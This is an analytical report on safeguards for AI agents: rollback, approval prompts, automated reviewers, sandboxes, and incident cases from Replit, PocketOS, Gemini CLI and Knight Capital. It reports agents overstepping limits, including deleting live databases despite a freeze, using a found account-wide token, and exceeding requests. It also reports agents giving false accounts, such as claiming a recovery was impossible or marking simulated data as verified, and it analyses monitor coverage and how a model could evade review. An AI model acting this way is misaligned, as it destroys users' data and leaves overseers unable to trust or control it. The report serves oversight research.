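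STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 problems in a test called AIOpsLab when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it could make only one attempt. This suggests that failed repairs, if not undone, left the system being repaired in a state where later attempts rarely succeeded. The test had only 13 problems, but the difference between three and nine is large.

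STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second test, ITBench, but that result is weaker evidence of how well it repairs real faults. In eight problems it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting the failed component made the artificial fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work for real faults that persist after a restart.

### Task success and harm

The evaluations of AgentRewind and STRATUS mainly measure how many tasks each system completes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) uses the same kind of measure for a system in which a second model decides when to roll back and how far. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. These results are good evidence that rollback makes agents more capable, but only indirect evidence that it makes them safer.

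Task success scores do not measure whether a rollback undid the harm an agent caused. If an agent using AgentRewind emailed the wrong customer, rewound and then finished its work correctly, the run would count as a success because its final files would pass the test, even though rewinding would not unsend the email. STRATUS failed to solve four of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. If its undo worked, it left those systems no worse than it found them, but the score does not distinguish this from a failed repair that made the fault worse.

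One way to prevent harm is to block actions that cannot be undone. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that does this with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, mostly for weaker models. For the strongest model on airline tasks, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues point out that the score does not measure prevented harm. When the gate blocks the cancellation of a booking, it may have prevented an expensive mistake or stopped the model from doing what the customer asked.

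Research on recovery is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between sessions. Only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after that information had become corrupted, or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, so such work may be even rarer in the field they covered. Their count is an estimate and predates AgentRewind, UndoBench and Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

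## Records from deployed coding agents

Logs from coding agents can show whether people use a control in ordinary work or switch it off, which tests on prepared tasks cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their logs. Independent researchers have studied public session logs and interviewed programmers.

### Approval and rejection rates

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

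Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone is not enough to tell how well users catch dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse about 300, so most of their refusals must be for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. One user's 300 refusals might include all 10 dangerous requests, while another who refused 300 at random would probably stop none of them, and both would have a 97% approval rate. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its study with planted commands.

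Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. But a plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and users may reject a plan just because they want a change. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that these users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Programmers object far more often once they see what the agent has done. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. That figure includes ordinary corrections and reports that something didn't work, so much of it is unrelated to safety. Still, it fits GoEX's assumption that people judge results more readily than commands.

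### Users who turn the prompts off

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people see. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking for approval. Nearly all of them had written a broad one. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive as allowing every command, because the agent can write a Python script that does whatever the shell can do. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

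Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with restrictions turned off. These users work at a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to fully explain these settings.

Users also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

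That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose edits the user can revert, but an interruption cannot stop an action that has already taken effect. The rise may also be partly due to experienced users giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

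Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In their sessions, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers they studied were early adopters who worked in public, so both results could be right. A company that relies on the agent to ask for clarification should check its own logs.

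### Why practitioners approve

Logs record a user's click but not the reason for it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their decisions and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people were describing their own behavior.

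One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests and said there were too many to read. Another, with three hours to deliver some code, would let the agent write it, test that it worked and ship it unread. Some had a better reason to pay less attention, because the agent ran in a sandbox and could do little damage outside it. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment.

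An approval can reflect fatigue, a deadline, or reasonable reliance on another control. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against building software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a tired user approves 20 deletions without reading them, a system that learns from those clicks may stop requiring approval for deletions.

Almost all the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant administrator rights. The researchers recruited these volunteers through contacts and social media, and the answers describe intentions. Anthropic's testers, who had to approve or reject commands, approved most of the dangerous ones they saw.

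### Permitted actions that exceed the task

Some interviewees had trouble with agents that stayed within their permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it sometimes created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory document. A check against permissions alone would have passed all these actions, so catching them would have required comparing them with the request.

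Refusals can also be too narrow. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires a password, not just access to one password file.

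Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118 such cases. The agent had broken an explicit instruction or limit in 38.3% of them and gone beyond the request in 10.2%.

Most of the cases were cheap to put right:

| Consequence | Share of cases |
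|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.5% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 cases) |
| No damage, or not visible in the log | 0.99% |

Most of the 11 serious cases involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 (about 45%) affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the cases that were easy to reverse. The count of 11 is rough, because the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of the cases the experts checked. The count also leaves out damage that nobody noticed or mentioned.

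The low rate of lasting damage comes from logs of agents working under supervision. The logs show how the problem ended in only 9.3% of cases, but in 91.5% of those, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. An unsupervised agent could make the same mistakes and leave more of them unfixed.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and under auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10.

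The first scale measured severity. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action inside the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could set aside harm that users had requested.

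Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manually approved sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags as well. The invented figures below show how the same gap could arise with equal amounts of harm:

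| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 24 | 24 |
| All flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, the pipeline flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something. Different flagging could equally make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. The number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode would help settle the question, but Anthropic did not publish them.

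Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions would include more work on live databases, where serious harm is possible, and fewer harmless experiments. The manual figure could then be higher even if both controls worked equally well.

Auto mode's reviewer most often fails by misjudging what the user consented to, and the grading model had to make a similar judgment, so it could miss the same errors. If both treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, auto mode would let the action through and the grader would not count it as unrequested. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode is safer, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is not a reliable estimate of how much safer.

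### How much of an agent's work a reviewer sees

OpenAI's records show how few actions reach an output check when a sandbox handles the rest. Trębacz and colleagues published this snapshot of Codex at work inside the company, which they call illustrative:

```
10,000 actions
   9,280  ran inside the sandbox, without review
     720  went to Auto-review
            713  approved
              7  denied
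                   4  continued by a safer route
                   3  stopped to ask the user
```

Manual mode would have interrupted somebody for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for three. The snapshot does not show whether the seven denials were correct or any of the 713 approvals was a mistake.

The reviewer saw 7.2% of the actions, so its miss rate says nothing about the other 92.8%. The share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops depends on both how many reach it and how many of those it catches:

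```
share stopped = share that reach the reviewer × (1 − miss rate)
```

If three of every ten dangerous actions happen inside the sandbox, Auto-review would stop about 63% of all dangerous actions (0.7 × 0.903), using the 9.7% miss rate from OpenAI's test of overeager actions. A better reviewer could raise that to 70% at most.

The sandbox limits what the unreviewed actions can do, but an agent inside it can still overwrite a user's unsaved work or write faulty code that someone later runs elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions, or submit a request that seems harmless.

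OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that administrators let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run without approval even outside the sandbox. A network policy permits familiar destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for the rest. OpenAI logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks, so its security team can investigate actions that no reviewer saw beforehand.

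The share of calls that reaches a reviewer depends on where the developer draws the boundary. In the SWE-BENIGN collection, more than half of the calls would have gone to auto mode's reviewer. Claude Code's optional sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. With fewer prompts, people can give each one more attention, but the sandbox's settings matter more.

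### Accounts that companies choose to publish

Anthropic describes three cases inside the company in which auto mode stopped an agent's action. In the first, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, during a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In each case, the agent then found a safer route or consulted the user.

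These accounts show that agents propose seriously harmful actions in real work and that a validator can stop them. The cases also suited auto mode. Its reviewer never sees tool results, but the public destination, the size of the deletion and the excessive role were probably all apparent from the proposed action and the user's request. Three successes don't show how many similar actions the reviewer missed.

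Customer accounts have the same limit. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial. The article treats this as evidence that the validator does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. With Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in a session with 26 harmless reviewed calls is:

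```
1 − (1 − 0.004)^26 ≈ 10%
```

Gusto's sessions may be longer or shorter than that, and its false-block rate may differ. To show that the denials were useful, the company would have to check how many were correct.

The article is more informative about where customers stop trusting auto mode. A Gusto engineer goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production infrastructure, and a Nuro engineer does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept human review for actions that could affect others before anyone could undo them.

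Most developers publish less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. They found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Published figures therefore come from an unusual group of companies. The Next Web, discussing a separate OpenAI paper on Codex use, noted that OpenAI's staff may not be representative and that no third party had verified the usage figures.

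### Agents outside coding

Anthropic's study of autonomy includes a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

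Anthropic's 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. It is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, but they counted each tool once, while Anthropic counted every use.

The averages do not show whether people reviewed those 8,000 irreversible actions. About 27% of all calls appeared to have no human involvement, and in principle these could include every irreversible action. Human involvement was also less common in complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The true rates of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having it when they had none, although customers may have reviewed some actions later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the calls may have been simulations.

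Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, so it could not detect cumulative violations such as the shop's 400 refunds.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Programmers can run an agent's code, compare versions and revert changes before release. They can also read the commands they approve. An office worker asked to approve a shell command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" may not know whether it is safe. For this reason, Anthropic runs the code of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a virtual machine rather than relying on such approvals. The virtual machine is a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared. This protects everything outside those folders, but a compromised agent could still damage the files inside them.

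## Incident reports from agents and automated trading

Logs of ordinary work contain few serious accidents. Only 11 of the 16,118 objections that Tang and colleagues found involved damage that was hard to reverse. Researchers studying how such accidents happen rely mostly on public reports from the people affected.

### 290 reports of misused files

Before building the staging system YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

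Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. The researchers analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions as they went. The counts are approximate because the people who wrote the definitions also corrected the labels.

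One report can have several causes:

| Where the failure lay | Reports | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model | 218 | A safeguard that failed (147) |
| The model | 168 | An action that did not match the user's intent (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Approval given automatically (80) |

The second form of review failure, in 31 reports, was a prompt that didn't show what the action would do, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py". Some reports had both forms, so the two counts add up to more than 105. In most of the 105 reports, the user had switched review off, so the reports are weak evidence of how well people judge the requests they read.

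The software's safeguards often restricted only some of the ways an agent could do the same thing. In 77 reports, a rule restricted the agent's built-in tools but not its shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with a built-in tool could delete it with a shell command. Strict rules also caused trouble, as when one user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

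Prompt injection contributed to only 21 reports. Its true share may be higher, because people notice a missing folder more easily than a stolen password.

Of the reports with enough detail to judge recovery, 40% described a permanent loss, 29% a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% an easy recovery. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

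### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a web app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database ran on Replit, according to a news story quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that the agent should change nothing. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

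Besides ordering the freeze, Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Both controls were instructions to the model, and no software appears to have enforced either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Until then, an agent doing development work could evidently write to live data.

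Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored an explicit instruction. In 28 reports, some of them among those 38, the software had dropped an instruction from the agent's context when it shortened a long session, so even a better model could not have followed it.

Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's own rollback. The agent had said that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent's claim could have lost recoverable data by not trying the rollback.

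### Files moved to a missing folder

Days later, a user trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to rename the current folder and move the files into a new subfolder. Vanlightly describes the incident in *Remediation*, based on a post the user later took down.

The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked and moved the files one at a time to the missing folder, which destroyed them. Vanlightly does not explain how this happened, but some move commands treat the name of a missing folder as a new file name, so each file overwrites the one before.

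The only control in Vanlightly's account is the agent's own check. The agent listed the original folder, found it empty and declared the step complete. But the folder would have been empty whether the move had worked or destroyed the files, so the agent needed to look in the destination.

When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it failed because it looked for files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly reports no recovery and argues that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the false assumption that caused the damage can also make the repair fail.

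### A deletion request to a cloud provider

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a problem unrelated to the live database when it decided that deleting a storage volume would help. The agent found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume, which held the live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the request also deleted the volume's backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

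Railway had controls that might have prevented this, but they did not apply to the agent's request. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process made account-wide tokens the easiest to get. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that users could cancel it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately.

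Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asks for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replies that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard and that the deletion is permanent.

PocketOS was luckier, because Railway had recovered its data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab says the request had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that it had since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within that time, as they would with a live reservation system but not with an archive that nobody opens for a month.

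Human approval might not have stopped this request. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer who saw only the command could not have known that the volume held the live database.

### A test copy linked to the originals

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files from a program for analyzing historical stock options data, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent completed ten of 11 tasks. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and, in 103 seconds, deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live.

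The main control was the copy, a homemade form of staging, and it failed because it was still connected to the originals. The developer had also saved earlier versions in Git, but the agent deleted much of that data too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Zhong and colleagues note that Git is generally vulnerable to this because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete like any other.

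This case rests on a Reddit post that is no longer available, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged. In a later case, on 4 November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a task to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

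### Knight Capital

Stock brokers have let software act without approval for much longer, and one of their failures is far better documented than any of these cases. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than 460 million dollars through a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

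The router had 212 small customer orders to fill. In 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and made about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of stock it did not own.

The fault came from a router function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders carrying that setting started it again on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the function kept running after those orders were complete.

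Knight had several controls, but none could stop the router:

- Checks earlier in the process examined customers' orders, which were valid. Nothing compared them with the orders leaving the router.
- A price limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, but no software linked the limit to the router.
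- A monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That restored the old function on those servers too, and incoming orders still carried the setting that switched it on. Rolling back only part of a system can be worse than leaving it alone, as with restoring an agent's memory but not its files.

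### The market access rule

A rule that Knight was supposed to follow already required better checks. The market access rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
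- its price or size is out of bounds, whether alone or together with others over a short period;
- it appears to be a duplicate.

The broker must also restrict trading to approved people and accounts, and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. In the four-stage scheme, the three kinds of rejection are output controls. Limits on combined orders address cumulative violations, such as the shop's 400 refunds.

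The SEC criticized both the number and the position of Knight's checks. It concluded that Knight needed a check immediately before orders went to the market, because earlier checks could not catch an error made by the router itself. The same problem arises if a developer validates an agent's plan but not the tool calls that follow.

Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they met the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but did not broadly reconsider its other checks on wrong orders. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC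 press release (2013).

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a system from taking further action. It can be used before anyone finds the fault, so it would have suited Knight, whose staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but no procedure for halting the router. The SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

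The unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second:

```
(3.5 billion + 3.15 billion) / (45 × 60 seconds) ≈ 2.5 million dollars a second
```

At that rate, a switch linked to the account's 2 million dollar limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A person who took five minutes to act would have let through around 740 million dollars of trades. Stopping after five minutes would still have been far better than stopping after 45, but for software this fast the switch has to work automatically.

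Kill switches are less useful against agents that do all their damage in one action. PocketOS's agent needed only a single request, so there was nothing left to stop. In the September case, the deletions took 103 seconds, and an automatic limit on the number of deletions could have saved most of the files. Stopping an agent partway can also cause problems, such as leaving a customer database with only some of its records updated.

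### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, which is the closest that stock markets come to rollback. Under rules described in the Federal Register (2010), an exchange cancels a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price is far enough from a reference price, usually the last sale price, so a trader's mistake is not enough on its own.

On the day of Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades priced at least 30% above or below the stock's opening price and let the others stand, as Daily Maverick reported. The exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares had risen from 3.50 dollars to 14.76 dollars.

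Knight had to keep the rest. Popper (2012) reported that Knight lost 440 million dollars, slightly less than the SEC's later figure, when it sold the stock it had bought by accident. In the terms used for agents, this sale was compensation, and it cost Knight most of its money because the market had moved against the company.

A narrow rule on cancelling trades protects the people on the other side. Those who traded with Knight could not have known that its order was a mistake, and some would already have resold the shares or made other trades that depended on them. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, as saying that clear rules about which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she later said the SEC had no concrete plan to change those rules.

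### Controls that could have caught each fault

With hindsight, at least one control could have caught or prevented each failure:

| Case | Control | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Permissions that keep a development agent out of live data | Process |
| Gemini CLI | A check that the destination exists before any file moves | Output |
| PocketOS | A token limited to the project the agent was working on | Process |
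| PocketOS | A delay before any deletion becomes final | Output |
| September 2026 deletion | A list of the affected files, including those outside the copy | Output |
| Knight Capital | A comparison of orders leaving the router with customers' orders | Output |

These judgments are easy to make once the fault is known, but beforehand a developer would have had hundreds of possible checks to choose from and little reason to prefer these. The cases also don't show how often the checks would block legitimate actions. A delay on every deletion would have helped PocketOS, but it would also keep sensitive data on a server for two days after a customer asked for its removal.

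A validator configured to enforce Lemkin's freeze could also have blocked the deletion at the output stage. At Knight, a second technician could have noticed the missed server long before the system generated any orders.

### What incident reports can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. The PocketOS case showed that an agent could get around a 48-hour delay by using a different interface. That was reason enough for Railway to close the gap, largely regardless of how often such failures happen.

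Incident reports cannot establish how common a failure is, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users more likely to post on GitHub. The 97 reports would imply a rate of about one in 10,000 if they came from a million sessions, and about one in a million if they came from 100 million. Unreported accidents would raise either figure.

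People are also more likely to report severe accidents. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, less than 1% of the cases with visible damage were hard to reverse, whereas 40% of the public reports with enough detail to judge described a permanent loss. The two teams used different definitions, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from which accidents people choose to report. Public reports also underrepresent controls that work, because people rarely write about a deletion that was blocked.

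The cause of an accident can be disputed. In October 2026, the finished episodes of a Swedish television show disappeared from a production server weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted them, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Both accounts could be true if a person gave the agent access it should not have had.

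An agent's explanation of an accident is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted. The same agent was also wrong about the rollback. The SEC could work out what happened at Knight from the company's code, emails and trading records. For most agent accidents, the public has only a post by the person who lost the data and sometimes a reply from the company that sold the tool.

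## Studies that compare controls at different stages

An incident report often identifies a control that would have prevented the accident, but it doesn't show how many other accidents the control would prevent. To compare controls, researchers need to test them against the same failures or attacks.

### Tracing errors through failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures in 95 runs back to the errors that started them. The runs came from two public collections in which teams of agents tried to answer questions or write programs. Claude, an AI model, read the full record of each run and noted where the error began, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and which kinds of control could have caught it.

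The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. Most of the other errors came from misread results, garbled messages between agents and faults in tools.

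In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

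Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped the renaming. But sending a message and waiting are ordinary actions, so a validator that checked each action separately would have had no grounds to block them.

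### Which controls would have reached the errors

Wang and colleagues counted a control as reaching an error if it could have observed the error and acted on whatever the error had affected:

| Control | Stage | Runs reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the record | Depends on when it runs | 74% |
| Task contract fixed at the start | Process | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | Process | 43% |
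| Human review | Output | 33% |
| Rules applied to each tool call | Output | 32% |
| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | Process | 4% |

A task contract records the goal, the limits and the evidence that will count as proof of success, and stays fixed while the agent's plan changes. The judge is a second model that reads the evidence the agents ignored. The judge can only detect errors, so a developer has to connect it to something that stops the agent.

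The judge's advantage depends on what it can read. Much of the ignored evidence was probably in tool call results. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode never receives those results, so it could not detect a search result that contradicts the agent's assumptions.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have had the same fault. Even in the 35 runs, a person or another control would have had to detect the error first.

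These figures are weaker evidence than experimental results because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. "Reached" is a model's judgment, made with hindsight. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely people would agree with that judgment, but they compared the starting points the model identified with the decisive mistakes that people had marked in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. With 95 runs in total, each share also has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

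The study included only failed runs, so it does not measure how often each control would have interrupted a run that was going well. No run had human participants, which makes the figure for human review especially hypothetical. No run affected an outside system either, so the study cannot show how well any control prevents or repairs a wrong payment. The 4% for separating instructions from data probably reflects the tasks, which were ordinary questions and programming problems rather than attacks.

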